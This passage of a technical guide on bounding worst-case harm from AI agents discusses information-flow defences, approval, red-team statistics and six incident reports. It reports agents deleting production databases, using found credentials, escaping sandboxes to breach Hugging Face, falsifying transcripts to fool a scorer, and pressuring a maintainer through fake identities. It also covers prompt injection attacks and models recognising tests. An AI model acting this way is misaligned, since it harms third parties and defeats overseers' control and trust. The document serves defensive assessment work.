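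Operating a computer is also difficult to plan in advance, and each branch added to a plan is another that an attacker might steer. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such tasks averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the agent plan as it goes. It gives each piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. The labels combine as in Denning's model, so a summary that draws on any untrusted data is also untrusted.

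FIDES checks these labels before a tool call. One basic policy allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced it, and another allows data to be sent only to people with permission to read it.

Because labels accumulate, a single untrusted email would leave an ordinary agent stuck under the first policy. FIDES therefore puts untrusted results in variables that the planning model can pass to other tools without reading. If the plan depends on the contents, the planning model can query an isolated model that has no tools. A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker only one bit of influence, so a policy may allow the agent to act on it.

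The guarantee covers direct flows of secret data. It leaves out indirect ones, such as what an observer could infer from the order of the agent's calls. With the checks on, no attack in AgentDojo broke the policies. The share of tasks that GPT-4o, now an old model, completed without any attack was:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
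| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent subject to the same checks. But an unprotected agent averages 84% across the four groups, while FIDES averages 50%. Some of this loss is intentional, since many banking tasks involve following instructions in a file. A stronger model raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%.

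Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, applied FIDES's policy to AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent. Task completion fell from 83.7% to 33.2%, and the attack success rate fell from 14.1% to 0.6%. They then tried narrower rules, which checked whether the user had asked for each action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. With these rules, the agent completed 62.5% of tasks, and still only 0.9% of attacks succeeded.

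Enforced rules can make an agent more useful. Palumbo and colleagues turned an airline's customer-service rules into code that blocked forbidden calls and told the agent why. The average success rate across three newer models rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, and running times changed by less than 7%. Checks on a general-purpose tool tend to slow the agent more. *Flowsh* (2026), which tracks information through an agent's shell, increased running times by 25% to 34%.

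FIDES and CaMeL both assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. A malicious employee could therefore still misuse the agent, so a worst-case estimate shouldn't treat either design as protection against every cause of harm. The estimate can rely on a check inside a tool if that check refuses certain data or recipients regardless of who wrote the plan.

### The Rule of Two

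Meta's Rule of Two requires supervision for any agent that combines untrusted input, access to private data or systems, and the ability to cause outside effects. The rule is much easier to apply because it needs no labels or second model. An unsupervised agent may switch from one permitted pair of these properties to another during a session. For example, it could browse the internet without private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening internal systems. It then couldn't send the data out, even if it had picked up an instruction online to do so.

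Meta says following the rule reliably reduces the severity of attacks, but it reports no measurements of security or lost usefulness. It acknowledges that the rule works poorly for background jobs, where asking for approval may be disruptive or ineffective.

The rule also doesn't account for how much data an agent could leak. Even after the company binds each lookup to the ticket's author, the support agent can still read strangers' text, access a private record and send email. Under the rule, it needs as much supervision as when it could leak 40,000 records. The rule is useful for deciding which agents need a full estimate, but it can't replace one.

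### Hiding a tool until the agent needs it

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes hiding dangerous tools from the model until it needs them. In its method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, each tool has a description that lists the facts it requires, the facts it produces, its risk level and any facts that authorise its use. Before each step, software outside the model searches for the sequence of tools that reaches the goal with the lowest total penalty, where riskier tools carry larger penalties. The software then shows the model only the tools needed for the next step.

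If the next step uses a risky tool but the fact that would authorise its use hasn't been established, the software offers a tool that can establish it, such as one that confirms the recipient. If no trusted tool can do so, the software requests human help.

Iyer and Babu tested the method on 80 tasks they had written, each with three versions of an injected instruction. Each of seven hosted models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon made the injected high-risk call in 25% of runs with a comparison filter that selects the next useful tool but ignores risk. With gating, none made that call, and all still completed every task that legitimately required a risky tool. Gating increased token use by about 17%.

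All seven models scored exactly 25% because of how the test was built. The simpler filter exposed the dangerous tool too early in 20 of the 80 tasks, and the researchers forced the models to choose a tool wherever the hosting service allowed it, so the models had little opportunity to refuse. The result confirms that a model can't use a tool the harness withholds, but it doesn't show how often gating would help on tasks someone else wrote.

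The protection fails if injected text can forge the authorising fact. When Iyer and Babu allowed this, the attack rate returned to 25%, the same as with the simpler filter. The open-ticket restriction on send_email has the same weakness, because a stranger can authorise an email to himself by opening a ticket.

Gating also doesn't restrict how the agent uses a tool once it is authorised. Every ticket needs a reply, so the support agent would routinely gain access to send_email. It could then send 1,000 records to any address, and its worst case would still be 40,000.

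### Approval by a person

Requiring human approval limits the worst effect an agent can complete to what the reviewer allows. A reviewer can handle unusual requests that a fixed rule would refuse, but has to be available and pay attention. OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, because they can learn little from the name of a familiar service.

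*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) counted the approvals agents needed for the AgentDojo tasks they completed. With the model o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals across the whole benchmark. Asking only when an action failed a label check reduced the average to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8, with similar completion rates.

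Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when it plans. With another model, o4-mini, it needed fewer approvals than FIDES (19.2 versus 36.8) but also completed fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%).

Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse untrusted data, which it then treats as trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. But if one of those tasks is a hidden instruction to send money, the same endorsement allows it too.

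Fewer requests should reduce approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests and just accept them. This is plausible, but the evidence for agents is indirect. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier research on other kinds of warnings, and their own experiment assumes that the person stops every harmful action. It measures how often an agent interrupts someone, but not how carefully that person still reads after many requests.

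Even an attentive reviewer makes mistakes, and an attacker can keep trying. If a reviewer misses one bad draft in 100 and the mistakes are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 100 bad drafts gets through. With the original lookup tool, a single approved draft could contain the whole database. The company should therefore limit what the agent can read before relying on someone to check what it sends.

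For the support agent, a person is most useful for requests that the narrowed tools can't handle, such as the one from the son writing on behalf of his mother. These should be rare enough for a staff member to check each one properly. The staff member can look up the mother's record under their own account, so the agent never has the record.

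## Testing the estimate

The support agent's worst-case figures come from reading code and policies and doing arithmetic, any of which could introduce a mistake. Testing may reveal a mistake before an attacker finds it. One way to test is red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system with its owner's permission to find out what a real attacker could achieve.

### Two bounds and the gap between them

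A successful attack gives a lower bound on the worst case, because an attacker could do whatever the testers did. Analyzing permissions and enforced limits gives an upper bound. The assessor knows only that the worst case lies somewhere between the two.

Suppose the company adds send_email with a quota of 50 lookups an hour, so the analysis puts the worst case at 800 records between log reviews. Test results would change the bounds like this:

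| Result | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| No tests yet | 0 | 800 |
| A hundred malicious tickets all fail | 0 | 800 |
| One malicious ticket obtains another customer's record | 1 | 800 |
| A script makes the calls directly and obtains 800 records | 800 | 800 |
| The script obtains 850 records | 850 | The analysis was wrong |

The script sends calls directly to the server with the agent's credentials, without using the model. This is a fair test because the estimate already assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent. A quota counter that resets on the hour would allow 850 records, and to catch this the script has to run for 16 hours, starting at about half past the hour. Testers should also run several copies of the script at once to check that they share one quota.

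Researchers sometimes use "upper bound" in a weaker sense. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* calls the success rates in its public competition an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants knew more about each agent than most real attackers would. A more skilled attacker could still exceed those rates, because nothing enforces them as a limit.

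### Building a test that measures effects

An agent's own account of what it did is poor evidence. In most scenarios in that competition, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also hid it from the user, and thousands of attacks still succeeded. A test should therefore measure what the agent changed or sent. For the support agent, the company could do this in six steps:

1. Build a copy of the real environment with the same tools and limits. Its mail server should accept messages to any address but deliver none, and the copy should have no route to real systems, because agents have attacked real systems during tests.
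2. Fill the database with 40,000 invented customers. Give each one several details that appear nowhere else, so that testers can recognise a leaked record even if the agent rewords it.
3. Save the starting state, including the database, drafts, mailboxes, files and permissions.
4. Run the agent on the test tickets.
5. Compare the final state with the starting state, and count the customers whose details the agent sent to someone else.
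6. Restore the starting state before the next run.

*MobileGym* (2026), a simulator for agents that operate phones, compares the whole environment in this way and reports every change the task did not call for. This can reveal harm that a narrower check would miss, such as a stolen file saved under an unexpected name.

*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) uses code both to create the starting state and to check the result, which makes a test easier to repeat exactly. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has two rules worth copying. It counts harm even if the agent later repairs it, and it marks a result "unresolved" if the test fails to collect its evidence, unless other evidence has already established harm.

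In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) measured how much a transcript leaves out. One AI judge read the record of what an agent did and said, while another inspected the environment afterwards without seeing that record. Both judges gave a verdict on 127 cases of real harm. Both caught 66, only the environment judge caught 33, only the transcript judge caught 10, and neither caught 18. In two of the three test environments, the transcript judge caught 53% of the harms, and the two judges together caught 94%.

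The environment judge raised more false alarms, flagging 14 of 86 harmless runs in the third environment, compared with 6 for the transcript judge. It also missed a deletion because it could not distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed. Saving the starting state would fix this. Transcripts are still useful because some harmful actions leave the environment unchanged. But Setia and colleagues found that a single judge given both kinds of evidence gathered less evidence and missed more harm than the judge given only the environment, so it is better to run two separate judges.

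### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent handles 300 test tickets without a failure. If the runs are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^300. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence comes from setting that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of clean runs. At a 1% failure rate, a busy agent that handled 2,000 tickets a day would fail about 20 times daily. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many clean runs it takes to rule out lower rates:

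| Failure rate to rule out | Failures at 2,000 tickets a day | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 a day | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2 a day | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1 every 5 days | 29,956 |

Ruling out an average of one failure a year at this volume would take about 2.2 million clean runs. If one failure can leak the whole database, even that rate may be too high.

These figures are too optimistic if the test tickets resemble one another. Testers often write several versions of the same ticket, and an agent that handles one version correctly will probably handle the others correctly too. With m versions of each ticket and a correlation of ρ between their results, n runs are worth roughly:

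n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the 300 tickets are 30 groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide as much information as about 158 independent runs. The highest failure rate compatible with the results is then about 1.9%, or 38 failures a day for the busy agent.

Harm that takes several steps needs a different calculation, because it matters whether a failed attempt erases earlier progress. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a four-step task in which the agent has failed all ten tests of each step. They calculate how many attempts at individual steps the agent could make in deployment while its chance of completing the task stays at or below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. It could make 169 attempts if each failure sends it back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

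When success is rare, ten times as many attempts make completion about ten times as likely if failures erase progress, but about 10,000 times as likely if they don't. An agent with long-term memory or a shared file store may keep progress between attempts, so the smaller number is safer to use.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a method meant to avoid millions of test runs. The method estimates how likely each test query is to produce the harmful behaviour, then extrapolates to the much larger number of queries in deployment. The forecast assumes that deployment queries will be of the same kind as the test queries.

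### Attackers who adapt

The 1% figure also depends on that assumption, and an attacker breaks it. If the agent fails on only one ticket in a million, random testing will almost certainly miss that ticket, but an attacker who finds it can submit it every time. Kaur points out that without some assumption linking the test inputs to the real ones, a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment.

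*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, tested automated attackers that tried to make a model call a tool unrelated to the user's request. In one comparison, Gemini 4 Argon resisted three weaker attackers in all 100 scenarios, with up to 150 attempts in each. If the scenarios were treated as 100 independent trials, that result would suggest a failure rate below about 3%. But an attacker built on Gemini 4 Argon itself succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts, and in 34 within the full 320 attempts it was allowed. One of the weaker attackers also succeeded in eight scenarios once it could read the defending model's reasoning.

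These rates show that a clean record can depend heavily on who was attacking. They don't predict how often real attacks would do damage, because the researchers had turned off the safeguards outside the model and the attackers' goals were mostly harmless actions.

Kaur counts 100 attempts by a tester as one trial if each is informed by the last, because the attempts are not independent. How much a failed campaign proves depends on the testers' skill. Suppose a red team breaks into 90% of vulnerable agents but only 10% of acceptably safe ones. If the team fails to break into an agent, the odds that the agent is vulnerable fall to a ninth of what they were. If the team instead breaks into 85% of acceptably safe agents, the odds fall by only a third. A company can check its testers' skill by first having them attack a version of the agent with a known weakness.

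Attackers can also wait until the test is over. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that no finite test can rule out an attacker who leaves the system alone until someone approves it. If approval allows H more tasks without inspection, such an attacker can cause this many extra failures on average:

H × (v − p) × q

Here v is the failure rate under attack, p is the normal failure rate, and q is the chance that an unattacked system passes the test. If v is 50%, p is 1% and q is 95%, the attacker causes about 465 extra failures in 1,000 tasks. A stricter test reduces this number only if it also rejects more unattacked systems.

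Monitoring after approval can reduce violations. In one of Singh's experiments, a monitor that could withdraw permission reduced them from 12 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, even though the attacker could see how the monitor worked. The agent also completed fewer tasks.

### Searching instead of sampling

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same ticket can lead to different actions on different runs. A few test runs will mostly show the common actions. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, May 2026) applies a framework called BOA, which searches through an agent's possible trajectories, the full sequences of model outputs and tool results that a run could produce.

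BOA builds a tree whose branches are different ways the model could continue. When a branch contains a tool call, the test environment runs it and BOA continues from the result. Within each turn, the search first covers a variety of branches, then concentrates on those most likely to become unsafe. A language model judges whether each trajectory is safe.

There are far too many trajectories to search them all, so the user sets a likelihood budget, ε. For each length, BOA works out how probable a typical trajectory is and ignores any whose probability is less than ε times that figure. The cutoff has to depend on length because every additional word makes a particular trajectory less probable. The result is a safety score from 0 to 1:

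safety score = probability of safe trajectories within the budget / probability of all trajectories within the budget

Lin and colleagues tested BOA on 72 prompts with four older open-weight models, two each from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, allowing up to 600 seconds per prompt. They compared it with a standard test that runs each prompt once and always takes the model's most probable next word. BOA found unsafe trajectories for prompts that models had passed in the standard test. Even on prompts that all four models had passed, the largest Llama model had an average safety score of only 0.88. The best averages across all 72 prompts were 0.53 and 0.52, but these don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included prompts that models had failed.

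It is also unclear exactly what the reported scores measure. The score is defined with trajectories weighted by probability, but in the description of the experiments it is the fraction of explored trajectories that were safe. Because the search favours branches that look unsafe, an unweighted fraction would make the agent seem more dangerous than it is.

If BOA finds an unsafe trajectory, the assessor has a lower bound and a concrete example to study. A perfect score does not give an upper bound, because the trajectories below the cutoff are each improbable but may be numerous enough to matter together. An attacker can also change the prompt, which may make an improbable trajectory likely. In seven prompt-injection cases, adding a defensive instruction raised one Qwen model's score from 0.80 to 1.00. That result applies to those seven prompts, within the chosen budget and time limit.

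### Large red-teaming exercises

The company Gray Swan ran a public competition with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people tried 1.8 million times to make 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces, and succeeded more than 60,000 times. Attacks hidden in content the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. When the organisers later tried a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models, most models broke nearly all the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

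*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a later Gray Swan competition that used newer models and only hidden attacks. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked. Participants broke even the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, in 13 of 37 scenarios. Attacks that worked on it also succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, so a company can't assume that a second model will stop an attack that got past the first.

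Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, released a benchmark in February 2026 for attacks that develop over several turns. It has 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments. The table shows the success rates for three of the six models:

| Type of attack | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user persuades the agent to do a harmful task | 59.8% | 46.2% | 27.2% |
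| A user splits the task into harmless-looking calls | 94.6% | 95.9% | 73.3% |
| Outside content gradually changes the agent's goal | 73.7% | 15.8% | 5.3% |
| Outside content adds a harmful task | 21.5% | 43.1% | 0.0% |
| Outside content plants false memories | 51.3% | 67.3% | 38.8% |
| Average of the five | 60.2% | 53.7% | 28.9% |

The paper gives GPT-5.1's overall rate as 69.9%, which doesn't match its figures for the five attack types. Claude's results show why a clean record against one type of attack is weak evidence about the others. Extra turns also helped attackers. When they tried to add a harmful task through outside content, a single message worked on GPT-5.1 2.1% of the time, compared with 21.5% for an attack spread over several turns.

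Newer models resist old attacks much better. Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, attacks carried over from Gray Swan's competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Their own attacker succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, which suggests that these low rates partly reflect how familiar the old attacks had become. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that security tests have to keep changing because attackers do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times, most recently in August 2026. The report also describes a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on agent software in commercial use, which is closer to what a company would deploy.

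For the support agent, these success rates are good evidence that the estimate is realistic in assuming a successful injection.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in deployment, in which case the test would understate the harm. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews the research on this. When asked, leading models can distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance. Artificially changing a model's awareness of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect differed between models. Another study found that adding or removing remarks about being tested had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

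A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so searching its written reasoning for remarks such as "this is a test" can miss this. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports how often models mentioned that they might be in a test. In a simulated sales job, an ordinary model did so in 25% of runs where it was told about monitoring and 10% of runs where it was not. In another task, it did so in one of 144 runs. On a separate benchmark, the rate was 6% to 23% for ordinary models but at most 1% for a model trained to show the behaviour under study. If testers had discarded only the runs that mentioned a test, they would have kept nearly all of that model's runs.

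Realistic test data should make it harder for the agent to recognise a test. The support agent's invented customers need plausible names and histories, and their tickets should include the spelling mistakes and irrelevant details that real customers write. Testers can also run the same tickets in an obviously artificial environment and compare the results. A difference would suggest that the agent's behaviour depends on whether it thinks it is being tested. If there is no difference, the agent may have recognised both environments as tests, or neither.

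The script that sends calls straight to the server avoids this problem because it doesn't involve a model. If the server refuses the script's fifty-first lookup in an hour, it will refuse the agent's too, whatever the agent believes about its situation.

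## Cases in which the estimate was wrong

A script can test only the limits an assessor has written down, and incidents sometimes expose routes the assessor never considered. Published accounts of six cases from 2025 and 2026 describe the agents' tools in enough detail to reconstruct the estimate a reasonable reviewer would have written beforehand. Hindsight makes the reviewer's job look easier in these reconstructions than it was.

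### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, an online service whose AI agent writes and runs software. The agent deleted his live production database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change.

Replit's AI agent deleted a production database during a code freeze. A reviewer who knew only that the agent did development work might have estimated the worst case as some lost code, but checking the agent's database permissions would have revealed the danger. The freeze didn't prevent the deletion because it was only an instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible (Fortune, 2025). He said Replit had since introduced automatic separation of development and production databases, which an estimate can count as a limit on the agent's access.

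The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself. According to NDTV, Masad said Replit had backups that users could restore with one click. The Stack quotes a description of rollbacks that mentions database changes but refers to the "entire development environment", so it is unclear whether a rollback also restores production data. An assessor would have to try restoring a production database to find out.

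PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car-rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, reports that in 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it in a single request to the hosting provider, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds, and the newest backup he could still recover was three months old.

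The agent used a token it had found in a file unrelated to its task. The Daily WTF, a site about programming mistakes, quotes Crane's explanation that PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Nobody at the company knew it could also delete stored data, and Railway gave no warning when they created it. A reviewer who judged the token by its purpose would have expected a broken web address at worst. A list of the credentials the agent could reach would have included the token, but the reviewer would also have had to look up its permissions or try it on a test project to learn that it could delete data.

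The reviewer could easily have been wrong about recovery as well. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the company's dashboard allowed 48 hours to reverse a deletion, while its API, the interface that programs use, deleted data immediately. Someone who tested a deletion in the dashboard would have recorded it as reversible, so a test of undo has to use the same interface as the agent. Railway eventually recovered all of the customer's data and extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

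The accounts disagree about who was at fault. Crane blames both Cursor and Railway, and accuses the wider industry of being quicker to advertise AI safety than to deliver it. Abdelwahab points out that deployment scripts rely on the API to carry out any authenticated request, and that the agent skipped protections Railway had already built. The Daily WTF criticises both Railway for its unrestricted tokens and PocketOS for keeping one in a file. Someone estimating the worst case doesn't have to decide who was at fault, because each criticism points to a separate way to reduce the harm. A narrower token would have prevented the deletion, and a delay or a backup stored elsewhere would have made it reversible.

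### A public issue and private code

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates an attack on GitHub's official MCP server in which a malicious public issue leads an agent to disclose private code. The attack illustrates Willison's lethal trifecta. In the demonstration, the user manages one public and one private repository through Anthropic's Claude Desktop.

A reviewer who checked the server's operations one by one would have found nothing wrong. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes that the attack used no bug in the server, and that the agent could read private data because it worked under the user's account. The reviewer might have written that the agent could do whatever the user could, and assumed the worst case was a bad edit to public code. Checking the operations in combination would have caught the leak, since this one server supplied all three parts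 of the trifecta. If the agent's credential had covered only the public repository, the same GitHub issue could not have exposed the private one.

According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, Invariant's researchers thought developers could avoid the problem by checking each action, but suspected that many would choose "always allow". GitHub (2025) later added a scan for secrets, such as access tokens, in tool calls that involve public repositories. This closes a common route for leaking credentials, but it won't recognise private source code or a business plan, so it does little to reduce the worst-case harm.

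### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit software flaws, with some safeguards turned off to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent worked in its own isolated container with tools such as a shell, Python, a browser and a package installer. The agents had no direct internet access and installed software from Artifactory, a package store OpenAI ran internally, using a credential that many workloads shared.

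Agents could write to the package store as well as read from it, and the store could reach the internet to fetch software. It did nothing to isolate its users from one another. METR, which evaluates AI models, adds in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents could leave messages there with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. A reviewer would probably have written only that an agent could wreck its own container, which OpenAI could replace.

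The agents exploited previously unknown flaws to reach the internet. They then used credentials that other people had exposed online to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

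OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | An alert reported scanning of the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
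| 5 July | Staff found that agents had gained administrator access to the store | They blocked the known flaw and removed the shared credential from new work; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again through a different flaw | None |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | An alert reported unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the test, and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

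Tracing paths would have revealed the danger even if nobody knew about the flaws. An assessor could have given the store its own node in the graph and supposed that it had an undiscovered flaw, as MulVAL allows. The graph would then have shown that both the internet and the other agents were reachable. By 5 July, OpenAI had evidence that the store did have such a flaw. Staff closed the route they had found, but the estimate should then have been based on the assumption that there were others.

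An assessor would probably not have predicted the agents' motive for attacking another company. OpenAI's technical report says they were looking for solutions to the test online. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They could already get the right answers by cheating, but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

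Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judges OpenAI's monitoring inadequate and points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt given to the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights the earlier signals. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to a faster response. METR could not establish why they didn't, because its investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's own investigation. METR also had to rely for much of the reading on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable.

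OpenAI says that its commercial products have safeguards the test lacked. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and harness from its coding product cut the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than a hundredth of what it had been. This greatly reduces the expected loss, but if the reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attacking agents, about seven would still have attacked. In the test, a single agent found and shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials.

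### Security tests with a live connection

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in July 2026, in which seven models tried to solve security challenges on simulated networks. The institute had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them.

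In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project, then created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that several cases came close to causing it and that preventing it depended on human vigilance.

A reviewer would have been right about the institute's own systems, which no agent tried to attack. The reviewer would probably have gone wrong by treating internet access only as a way to fetch tools. An open connection also lets an agent post messages or create accounts on any website that accepts them, and so reach the people who read those messages. The estimate also shouldn't have relied on the maintainer, who didn't know they were acting as a safeguard in someone else's test.

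The institute had considered the risk of internet access and accepted it for earlier models. It admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it could have applied a narrower limit here.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the cyber safeguards in its general-release models were off during these runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. A reviewer therefore can't learn what an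 agent will do by asking it, so UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) calls for test environments that prevent harm however the model behaves.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during Anthropic's own tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

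A reviewer who relied on the partner's description would have written "no network access" and concluded that the worst the agent could do was damage the simulation. The reviewer could have discovered the mistake in seconds by trying to open an outside web page from inside the environment.

Anthropic considers the incidents limited. Each involved a single copy of the model, which kept to its assigned exercise, never tried to hide its actions, and in some cases tried to stop. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But the model's mistaken belief that everything was simulated doesn't fully explain its behaviour. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions.

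### What recurs

| Case | Likely estimate beforehand | What it would have missed | Step that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Some lost code | Write access to production data | Reading the credential's permissions |
| PocketOS | A broken web address | A token that could delete data and backups | Listing credentials within reach; testing undo by the agent's route |
| GitHub demonstration | A bad edit to public code | One account covering public and private code | Checking combinations of tools |
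| OpenAI | A wrecked container | A shared store with its own internet access | Tracing paths, assuming an undiscovered flaw |
| UK AISI | Damage inside the simulation | Harm to anyone reachable online | Listing network routes |
| Anthropic | Damage inside the simulation | A live internet connection | Trying to connect |

In the first four cases, the credentials allowed more than their purpose suggested. PocketOS thought of its token as a domain token, and OpenAI had provided the shared Artifactory credential for installing packages. Both descriptions were accurate, but they covered only what the owner wanted the credential for. An inventory therefore needs separate entries for a credential's purpose and its permissions.

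OpenAI and Anthropic both wrongly assumed that their agents were isolated from the internet. Trying to connect directly would have exposed Anthropic's misconfiguration but not the problem at OpenAI, where the containers did block direct access. There, the assessor would also have had to test what each permitted service could reach on the agent's behalf.

If copies of an agent can write to the same place, the assessor should treat them as a single attacker with all their access and time combined. The simplest method, multiplying what one copy could do by the number of copies, would have understated the harm at OpenAI, where one agent's discovery became available to hundreds of others. The shared place may also be outside the company. In the UK test, one agent left instructions and accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used.

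Clearing a shared store between runs matters for the same reason. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator access.

Detection was slow in all three groups of security tests. OpenAI's alert on 19 July came eight days after its agents first ran code at Hugging Face. The UK institute's general security monitoring raised an alert up to three days after the unsanctioned actions began, and staff then stopped every run within an hour. Anthropic found three incidents in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. It found a fourth, from January, only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR.

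These delays would greatly increase the support agent's worst case of 800 records. With a quota of 50 lookups an hour, a stranger would have 9,600 records after eight days and all 40,000 after a little over 33 days. The estimate should cover the full time until someone stops the agent. That time can extend past a scheduled review, because reviewers can make the wrong decision, as OpenAI's staff did when they investigated an alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

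The logs may also be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The support agent's reviewers would be safer relying on the mail system's record of sent mail, as long as the agent can't change it.

### How far six cases generalise

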